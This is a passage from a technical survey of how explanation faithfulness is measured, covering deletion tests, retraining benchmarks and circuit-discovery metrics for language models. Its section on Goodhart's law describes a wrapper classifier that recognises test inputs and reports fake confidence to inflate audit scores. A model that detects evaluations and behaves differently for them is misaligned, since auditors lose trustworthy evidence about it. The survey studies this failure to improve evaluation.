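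A highlight can score perfectly on sufficiency but close to zero on comprehensiveness. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) give the example of a Wikipedia comment with two insults, only one of which a human annotator had highlighted. They subtract ERASER's sufficiency from 1, so that high is good, and on that scale the highlight scored 1.0 for sufficiency but 0.001 for comprehensiveness. The model could detect an attack from either insult alone, so deleting the highlighted one barely changed its prediction.

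An attribution ranks all the words, so someone has to decide how many to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues average over several lengths, using the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words:

$$\frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\big[m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\big].$$

Here |B| = 5 is the number of lengths, rₖ is the highlight of the kth length, and r₀ is empty. The averaged sufficiency has the same form. Since the scores depend on the model, they also report what random highlights get. These are the results for film reviews, where "attention" means the weights that a network uses internally to combine words:

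| Source of the highlight | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The random row is essential for interpreting the others. On the Wikipedia fact-checking data, attention got the same sufficiency as random highlights, 0.122, which would look respectable without that comparison.

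### Highlighting everything or nothing

Highlighting the whole text passes both tests, even though it doesn't single out any part of the text. Keeping only the highlight gives the model the same input as before, so the sufficiency is exactly 0. Deleting the highlight leaves an empty text, which usually lowers the model's confidence about as far as any deletion can.

An empty highlight always has a comprehensiveness of 0, but it can have a high sufficiency if the model makes the same prediction for an empty text. Carton and colleagues found this in a dataset of Wikipedia comments in which annotators had highlighted personal attacks. A harmless comment ending "have a good one" had no highlight. Its comprehensiveness was 0.0, but its sufficiency was 0.971 on their scale because the model predicts "no attack" even when given no text.

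Their repair measures every highlight against the empty input. Write ∅ for the empty text and define the null difference as the confidence that the model gains from seeing the text:

$$D = \max\big(0,\; m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j\big).$$

On their scale, the sufficiency of a highlight is S(r) = 1 − max(0, m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ). An empty highlight therefore gets S(∅) = 1 − D, and the best possible score is 1. Rescaling so that these two values become 0 and 1 gives

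$$S_{\text{norm}}(r) = \frac{S(r) - S(\varnothing)}{1 - S(\varnothing)} = 1 - \frac{\max\big(0,\; m(x)_j - m(r)_j\big)}{D}.$$

For an empty highlight, the last fraction is D/D, so the score is 0 instead of the 0.971 in the example. Comprehensiveness already starts at 0, so it only needs to be divided by D, the score for deleting the whole text.

After this normalisation, the highlights for harmless comments were barely more informative than empty ones. In the fact-checking data, deleting the evidence had seemed to matter much more for refuted claims than for supported ones. That gap mostly disappeared after normalisation, which suggests that it came from the model's bias toward one answer.

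The normalised score is unreliable when D is small. For the harmless comment, D is only 0.029, so a highlight that leaves the model 0.01 away from its original confidence scores 0.66, and one that leaves it 0.02 away scores 0.31. If D is 0, the score is undefined. It would also be unfair to say the annotators made a mistake, because the comment is harmless only in that it contains no insult, and a highlight can't mark something that is absent.

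### The price of length

Normalisation doesn't fix the other trivial explanation, highlighting the whole text, which still gets 1 on both scores. Highlighting ten words of a hundred-word review implies that the model could do without the other ninety, which highlighting the whole review does not. The shorter highlight therefore rules out more, but a score reflects this only if it takes length into account.

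The simplest way to control for length is to compare only highlights of equal length, as ERASER's averages do. Another is to subtract a penalty for each highlighted word. But the right length depends on the task. In the six datasets that Carton and colleagues studied, human highlights covered from 11% of the text (long film reviews) to 35% (short review snippets).

Counting words also doesn't show why a highlight is long. It may contain padding, or it may contain several pieces of evidence that would each have been enough. To tell these apart, Carton and colleagues use fidelity curves. They remove a random 5% of the words from the highlight and return them to the rest of the text, then do the same with 10%, and so on up to 100%. At each step they recalculate both normalised scores, averaging over several random choices. The shapes of the two curves indicate what the highlight contains:

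| Contents of the highlight | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Few words, all of them needed | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Redundant evidence | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
| Irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Words that work only together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

In a positive review, an explanation might highlight both "superb" and "excellent". If "superb" is dropped from the highlight, "excellent" can still support the positive verdict, so sufficiency stays high. But comprehensiveness falls immediately, because "superb" is now in the rest of the text, where it supports the same verdict. The reverse happens with "not bad". Dropping "not" from the highlight leaves only "bad", so sufficiency falls sharply, while comprehensiveness changes little because "not" by itself adds little support to the rest of the text.

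Human highlights were mostly redundant in the three datasets where the task was to classify a single text. In two of the three where the model had to compare a text with a question or claim, the highlighted words depended on each other. (The paper's discussion attributes the curves of the remaining dataset, on fact-checking, to irrelevant words. By its own table, two fast drops mean that the highlight is concise.)

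### Inputs unlike anything in training

The most common objection to all these scores, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised about deleted pixels, is that the model's confidence may fall only because the damaged input is unlike anything in its training data.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be for images. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information had survived, but the first network, trained only on intact photographs, could not use it.

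RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) tests an attribution method by deleting the pixels it ranks highest from every training and test image, training a new network on the result, and measuring how far accuracy falls. One test used artificial data with sixteen features, only four of them useful, and a deliberately reversed ranking that put the useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the useless features were deleted, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until useful features were deleted. On real photographs, the gradient and integrated gradients did no better under ROAR than a random ranking, although some methods that combine many noisy gradient estimates did much better.

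Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the attribution was supposed to explain the original network, not the retrained one. They reply that if accuracy drops, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network as well. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that this inference can fail. Suppose that each input is two random bits and that the correct label is the first bit. An attribution that always ranks the first bit higher, whichever bit the model relies on, contains no information about the model. It still gets the best possible ROAR score, because deleting the first bit removes all information about the label.

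Trivial explanations of this kind also do well on real images. On a dataset of bird photographs, deleting a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle covering half the image left 28%. Neither deletion depends on the model. Song and colleagues then blurred the maps that real attribution methods produced. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the map, but it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

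Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, doubt that the usual form of the objection is right. They point out that a fixed model's confidence fell because someone replaced part of the input and the model responds that way to the change. Their concern is what determines that response. Suppose a model has learned to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests a word's importance by replacing it with a blank symbol that never occurred in training. Every score then depends on the model's response to the blank, which comes mostly from its random starting weights and other training settings. This is a problem because people expect a highlight to reflect what the model learned from data.

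Hase and colleagues' remedy is to add damaged texts to the training data. For each example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets, but the explanation scores changed a great deal. For yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best comprehensiveness that any method achieved fell from 72.8 points to 47.8. For a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the best sufficiency worsened from −1.7 to 14.2. Hase and colleagues think the earlier scores were better because it is easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1 with inputs it has never learned to handle. Unlike ROAR, this method tests the same model that is being explained, but it has to be applied during training, so it can't help test highlights for a model that someone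 else has already trained in the ordinary way.

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, leave the model alone and do less damage to the text. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, xᵢ. Instead of deleting whole words, they set some of these numbers to zero at random:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i).$$

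The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and each entry of eᵢ is 1 with probability qᵢ and 0 otherwise. The word's importance, aᵢ, is between 0 and 1. The sufficiency test sets qᵢ = aᵢ, and the comprehensiveness test sets qᵢ = 1 − aᵢ, so an important word stays mostly intact in the sufficiency test and mostly disappears in the comprehensiveness test. Because the method uses every importance score, nobody has to choose a highlight length.

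To test whether this was an improvement, they counted how often each score rated a real attribution above a random one. Soft masking raised this rate from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. These rates are low, since choosing at random would give 0.5, though this may be partly because the count treats ties as failures. The check also assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, which Hooker and colleagues did not find for several methods on images. Soft masking also does not by itself exclude the trivial explanation. If an attribution may give every word an importance of 1, it will keep the whole text in one test and delete it in the other, and score perfectly on both.

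### Raising the score without changing the highlight

Hase and colleagues then search for the highlights with the best scores, which makes the scores a target. Even a crude search, which tries random highlights and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen with scores for explanations.

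They built a wrapper around an ordinary classifier. It contains a second network that recognises whether an input is a full text, a highlight on its own, or a text with the highlight missing. Full texts go to the original classifier as before. For a highlight on its own, the wrapper reports complete confidence in the original answer, and for a text without its highlight it reports none. The predictions on real film reviews stay the same, and so do the highlights, but the scores rise:

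| Source of the highlight | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the wrapper, random highlights scored better than any of the genuine methods did without it. The two scores can add up to at most 1, because comprehensiveness can be at most the model's original confidence, c, and confidence can rise by at most 1 − c when only the highlight remains. On one dataset, the wrapped version of LIME reached 1.00.

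The wrapper changes the classifier's behaviour only on inputs that nobody will ever submit, and leaves the reasons for its verdicts on real reviews unchanged. The scores are accurate in the sense that the wrapped classifier, which could be considered a different model, does lose all confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. Few developers would build such a wrapper by accident, but a company that knew which test an auditor would run would have a motive to build one. These scores are therefore better evidence when the developer had no stake in them.

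### Highlights that encode the answer

In some systems, one network (the selector) picks part of the input, and another (the predictor) sees only that part and gives the answer. DeYoung and colleagues treat such systems as faithful by construction, since the predictor can't have used anything else. They note in a footnote that this relies on a crucial assumption, that the two networks are independent.

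Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined systems that train the selector and predictor together. On images of handwritten digits, one such system selected a single pixel per image, from which the predictor identified the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel of a 7 looks the same as one pixel of a 3, so the selector had to recognise the digit itself and encode the answer in the pixel's position, for example by choosing one location for every 7 and another for every 3. Jethani and colleagues prove that this strategy is optimal, and that the optimal selection never contains more than one feature, whenever the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises longer selections.

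In a related failure, the highlights leave out features that matter. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to their risk of dying. A selector can use the troponin value to choose between the two and pass only the scan or only the X-ray to the predictor. The predictor then infers which case applies from which one it receives. Troponin never appears in the highlights, even though it affected every prediction.

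Keeping only the selected features does not reveal whether the selection encodes the answer, because the predictor has learned to decode it. Retraining doesn't help either, since a new network can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues propose training a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs with each feature hidden at random with probability one half. The positions of the visible features then give no information about the answer during training, so the evaluator cannot learn a code. If it cannot predict the answer from the selected features, the selection was probably encoding it.

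Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X's scores describe the evaluator and may not show whether a highlight is faithful to the model in use. Hsia and colleagues found that EVAL-X also misses some encodings. They took the model's predicted label for a film review and highlighted the words most typical of that label in the training data. They had decided in advance to count only a drop in accuracy of more than 10% as detection. The evaluator got 83.7% of reviews right with ten words and 92.4% with a hundred, compared with the model's own 92.5%, so neither drop counted as detection.

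These highlights depend only on the model's prediction, so any other model that made the same prediction for the same review would get the same highlight. The highlight is therefore trivial by the formal test of Günther and colleagues, described earlier, because it rules out no model that the prediction hadn't already ruled out. It may still be useful to someone who wants evidence that the review is positive, rather than an explanation of the model.

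### Choosing between tests that disagree

Even without gaming, different tests can favour different explanations. Shanklin and colleagues construct an example with four features, in which the model's score for the full input is 20. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The researchers compare three attributions, each highlighting the two features to which it assigns the largest values. Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they calculate infidelity, which here is the average squared difference between a feature's attribution and the drop in score from removing that feature.

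| Attribution | Highlighted features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The keeping and deleting tests favor different attributions. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but the model's score is only 1 when it is given just features 1 and 2. Feature 1 matters a lot when the other features are present and hardly at all when they are absent.

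Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight published criteria in a common form. Each one specifies which changed inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the criteria test different claims rather than measure the same quantity with different accuracy. Choosing a criterion therefore requires reasons from outside the mathematics, which can come from the form of the explanation and what it is meant to explain, from rules about what it must disclose, or from the purpose of disclosing it.

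They test this on a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling rejected applicants why they did not get credit. The procedure compares the applicant with a reference profile, uses a version of the Shapley value to divide the difference in risk score among the applicant's characteristics, and reports the largest shares. Some of its choices, such as the reference profile, are easy to assess. A notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, so the reference should be an approved applicant, preferably one who only just qualified. An official interpretation of the US rules gives a comparison with such applicants as an example. The procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile.

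Joint effects are harder to treat. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to the risk score together but nothing separately, while a late payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names the late payment and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either the late payment or the inquiries. If the bank had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

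Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two characteristics is bad, and both are, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes no effect to either. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases, but they fix the number of reasons before comparing notices, so a lender cannot improve its score by listing everything in the file.

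## Circuits that explain part of a model's behaviour

Researchers test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model, much as they test a highlight by deleting the rest of the input. The best-known example, described earlier, is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which continues "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification, after the grammatical term for the person who receives something.

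### How researchers find a circuit

A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 on their sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

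They found the circuit by working backwards from the output, using a technique called path patching. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence but replaced one head's signal, along chosen paths only, with its signal from a version of the sentence that had three unrelated names. If the original signal had carried information about the right name, the logit difference fell. They first looked for heads that affected the output directly, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on.

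The result is an account in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. A second group uses this to steer the attention of a third group, the name movers, away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. (Whether the model really carries out these steps is a further question, which researchers test by swapping activations between inputs.)

Early circuits took a lot of manual work to find, so more recent work automates the search. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections, or edges, between the components of GPT-2 small. ACDC ablates the edges one at a time and permanently removes any whose ablation changes the output by less than a set threshold. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, and an improved version averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does. The gradient methods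 are much faster, but they estimate each edge's effect separately and can misjudge the effect of removing many edges together.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, and F(C) for the average logit difference after ablating everything outside C. Wang and colleagues' first criterion, faithfulness, requires the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

to be small. For their 26 heads it was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

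A circuit can pass this test while missing half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer by itself. Each one alone is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that names only one of them is wrong about what would happen if it failed. The second criterion, circuit completeness, therefore requires the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

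to be small for every set K of the circuit's components, where C∖K is the circuit without K.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small are an example of this redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the backup heads took over the copying, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The researchers therefore included eight backup heads in the circuit. They suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one part.

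To show what the faithfulness score had missed, they also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. The two omissions have opposite effects on the logit difference, and these effects may partly cancel. But the naive circuit no longer matches the model when both lack the name movers.

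Testing completeness on every subset of the 26 heads is impractical, because there are about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same role, and found only small incompleteness scores for the full circuit. Then they searched for bad cases by adding heads to K one at a time, each time choosing the head that increased the score most. This produced scores as high as 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The full circuit did better than the naive circuit on the first two tests, but it failed this harder one about as badly as the naive circuit did.

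The third criterion, minimality, is meant to exclude unnecessary parts. For every component v of the circuit there should be some set K of other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In other words, removing v should matter at least once K has gone. This allows for redundancy, since a backup head matters only after the name movers have been removed. Every head in the circuit passed, but some only just, with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference.

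### What the circuit leaves open

The 87% applies to sentences from 15 templates. Wang and colleagues used their account to predict where the model might fail on other sentences. Since the mechanism relies on detecting the repeated name, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This is good evidence that the account captures part of the real mechanism. But it doesn't fully explain the new errors, because the heads that steer attention away from "John" also attend to the second "Mary", which never occurs in the original sentences.

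The circuit may also vary within the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families according to the wording of the template. It also cites a comparison in a larger version of GPT-2, where this task and one about the colours of objects shared about 78% of their attention heads. Knowing what a head contributes to one task therefore does not establish what else it does. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes induction heads, which researchers already knew could continue repeated sequences. In this task, they mainly pass on the position of the first "John".

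An average can also hide large errors on individual prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovered on each sentence. The middle half of these shares spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Because overshoots and undershoots can cancel out, a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on many of the sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

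### How the test changes the score

Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the procedure while keeping Wang and colleagues' circuit fixed:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the share recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use a head's value on one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
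| Ablate at every word position, not only the specified ones | Lower |
| Average over more sentences when computing the replacement | Higher |
| Test only sentences that name the giver first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The first row is particularly awkward because the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis gives the implausible score. They describe their circuit in terms of edges, so that test is ablating edges, but they ablated heads instead.

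A circuit can score above 100% because a model contains components that work against the right answer, and ablating them makes the answer stronger than in the intact model. The method of averaging can also inflate a score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The circuit recovers 3.5 of the total 4.1, or 85%. But its percentages on the two sentences are 75% and 500%, which average 288%.

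Some of these choices are avoidable mistakes, but others correspond to different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from known instructions, so that the correct circuit was not in doubt. The model reports what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One edge carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. An ablation that sets the edge to zero removes this information and the model fails, so the edge belongs in the circuit. An ablation that uses the edge's value from another input preserves the information, so the edge is unnecessary. Earlier researchers had compared the results of three automated methods with the circuit that includes the edge, although the methods search for the one without it, and concluded that the methods were imperfect. When the results were compared with the circuit without the edge, and all three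 methods worked on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

In GPT-2, replacing an attention head's output with zero tests for everything needed to produce a name, including the decision that a name should come next. Replacing it with its average over similar sentences tests only for the choice between names. The second test requires less of the circuit, so a score from it supports a narrower claim.

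### Scoring across all circuit sizes

A circuit that keeps the whole model is perfectly faithful, so faithfulness scores need to take size into account. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, do this by scoring methods instead of single circuits. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. The benchmark then calculates the faithfulness of each:

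$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to an altered version of the prompt, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. The empty circuit scores 0 and the whole model scores 1. Carton and colleagues corrected sufficiency in the same way. Mueller and colleagues make different kinds of circuit comparable by counting a head as all of its outgoing edges, and a fraction of a component's internal dimensions as the same fraction of its edges.

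If Cₖ is the method's circuit with a share k of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve. A high value means the method finds circuits that do the task well, and a circuit that outperforms the model raises it further. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1. Its best value is 0, and it counts faithfulness above 1 as an error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the distance for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

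These are some of the distances for the name task in GPT-2 small and for difficult school science questions in Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Science questions, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Attribution to whole components | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Attribution to edges, using averages | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Attribution to edges, using altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.18 |

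The last two rows differ only in the ablation the method uses while searching. The benchmark ablates with altered prompts, so methods that do the same while searching have an advantage.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the distance penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the answer. A method that ranks components by the size of their effect in either direction will include some of these in its small circuits, which lowers f. The objection is fair if the aim is to list influential components. But a small circuit that includes them without the components they normally counteract behaves differently from the model, and the distance is supposed to measure that difference.

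A more serious limitation is that small circuits contribute little to the score. Because the area is measured along a linear scale of size, the range from half the model to all of it accounts for half the score. This explains the results for random edges. If random circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model, the distance is 1 over the first half of the scale and averages 0.5 over the second, which gives 0.75. Now suppose a method's circuits recover nothing with 1% of the edges and everything with 2% or more. Its distance would be about 0.015, close to the best results in the benchmark, even though all its most informative circuits had failed. This failure would be visible in the faithfulness curve but not in the area.

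Another approach is to compare circuits at matched faithfulness, so that the smaller circuit wins. Khadka trained a program by reinforcement learning to remove edges from GPT-2 small, and scored what was left by

$$f = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{cut}}}.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's and the circuit's probabilities for the next word, and it is 0 when they agree. KL_cut is the divergence when every edge is ablated. For a task in which the model must match a pronoun to a name, the program first found a circuit of 628 edges with a score of 0.997. After some further training, it found one of 390 edges with a score of 0.995. The second circuit is almost as faithful and rules out 238 more edges.

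Khadka added two checks that a trivial circuit would fail. Ablating the circuit and keeping everything else should destroy the behaviour, which excludes circuits that the model could do without. A random circuit of the same size should not reproduce the behaviour, which excludes tasks so easy that any 600 edges would reproduce it. On all seven tasks that the program had not trained on, almost none of the behaviour remained when the circuit was ablated or when a random circuit was used instead.

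### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Comparing circuits of the same size removes one way to inflate a faithfulness score, but the score can still rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* showed this by comparing two measurements. The first is an ordinary faithfulness score, the KL divergence between circuit and model on 100 prompts. The second is how often the circuit and the model give the same answer on 100 new prompts, always with the ablated signals replaced by values from other prompts. For one task, completing a later year, the second measurement is instead the share of valid answers. The score misranks a pair of circuits if it ranks the one that does worse on the new prompts higher.

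The study first made pairs by hand, exchanging some of a known circuit's components for the same number from outside it, and found misranked pairs in all 14 tasks. It then compared circuits that four automated methods had produced. These are the results for the four tasks in ordinary language models:

| Search method | Misranked, values from other prompts | Average loss (points) | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss (points) |
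|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution | 15.9% | 1.8 | 44.1% | 4.1 |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.1 | 37.6% | 1.4 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 | 39.9% | 1.4 |
| Learned edge selection | 13.2% | 2.0 | 42.9% | 11.8 |

The loss is how much agreement a researcher would give up by trusting the score on a misranked pair. When ablation uses values from other prompts, the loss averages only one or two percentage points, so most of these mistakes are small. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely overall and still choose differently when the model's decision is close. Zero ablation does considerably worse, but the comparison favours using values from other prompts, because that method also sets the standard for the new prompts.

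The proposed explanation is that ablation disturbs the circuit as well as isolating it. The remaining components receive unfamiliar inputs from the ablated ones, and the circuit that performs best on those inputs may not be the one that best reproduces the model. To test this, the study restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits for 100 misranked pairs. In 96 cases, restoring some set of signals gave the better circuit the higher score, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

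The experiment is good evidence about the cause of the misranking, but it doesn't provide a better score, because the search could try up to 50 sets of signals for each pair and a restored signal may give the circuit information that it could not have computed. Agreement on new prompts also doesn't prove that a circuit is the real mechanism. In this test, the published circuit for completing Python documentation gave the same answer as the model only 34% of the time, compared with 99% for the name circuit.

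### A circuit that outperforms its model

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied a more general ability in larger models. If a prompt lists a dozen sentences, with "foo" after each pleasant one and "bar" after each complaint, a language model can label the next sentence correctly although nobody trained it to use these labels. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, they found that some heads store the type of each sentence at the position of its label. About ninety "reader" heads then look up the labels whose type matches the new sentence. Another two dozen heads, the "brakes", make whichever label came last less likely.

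They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. To test faithfulness, they kept a set of heads and replaced the output of all the others with values from a similar prompt. They did this only at the position where the model gives its answer, so everything that the model had stored at earlier positions remained intact. The margins below come from the differences that Gao and Gao report:

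| Heads kept at the answer position | Margin, labels like "foo" | Margin, labels like "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| About as many random heads | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao summarise the second row as about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label, but these figures give 49% and 59%. The random heads do no better than no heads, so the 79 heads clearly matter.

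Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit of 189 heads is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because nothing else in those layers is needed to get the right answer. But it is not an accurate copy of the model, since it more than doubles the model's margin. By the benchmark's formula, the 79 heads have a faithfulness of 0.59 and 0.51, and the 189 heads about 2.3 for both kinds of label. The larger circuit is much better by the performance ratio but much worse by the distance, because the unnamed heads in the later layers also reduce the margin on balance. An explanation of why the model is only moderately confident would have to include those heads.

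The result also depended heavily on the replacement values. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text, the named heads, random heads and no heads gave almost the same negative margins, which made a good circuit indistinguishable from an empty one. An early version that mixed prompts with different label pairs changed the results by up to 1, more than most of the margins in the table.

The researchers added a second set of heads because they had found the first using arbitrary labels. With meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", the named heads kept only between a quarter and a half of the part of the margin that came from the examples in the prompt. A second search, using prompts with meaningful labels, added 110 heads. When the labels are arbitrary, these heads attend to the same places but hardly affect the answer.

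This circuit is also far from minimal in the usual sense. Removing any one reader lowers the margin by at most 0.09, but removing twenty together lowers it by 0.74. Gao and Gao note that no head directly adds more than 0.2 to the answer, so an answer with a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven of them. They did not run Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which checks whether each head matters once others have been removed.

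### Many circuits for one computation

A search for the circuit behind a task may return a different one each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested what such differences mean. Their task is pure copying. The model sees five random words, a sixth word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common the words were in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They then used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, for a total of 75 circuits.

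The circuits for copying rare words were larger than those for common words and contained different edges, but other results suggest that the models copy both in a similar way. Edges found with only one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal signals between bands left the copying intact. Repeated searches within one band also returned different edges that did the same job.

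Finding no difference is informative only if the method could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small models on an artificial task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed that the models used different components for the two rules. Their method detected this difference. In the copying experiment, it could still have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points, and they did not look for differences between word positions or inside a single component. Researchers who build circuits from learned features instead of whole heads may be able to separate functions that share a component.

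The differences between circuits were visible only because the tests kept exactly the edges that ACDC had selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. If a head has fifty outgoing edges and the circuit includes one, these studies keep all fifty. In this study, keeping the extra edges raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This resembles keeping nearly the whole model, but is easy to overlook because the reported circuit still looks small.

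A high score is evidence that a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, but not that the model has no other way to produce it. The second claim would rule out much more, and these results are evidence against it.

### Four grades of minimality, and guarantees

The smallest circuit would seem to be the natural choice among many, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

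$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0,$$

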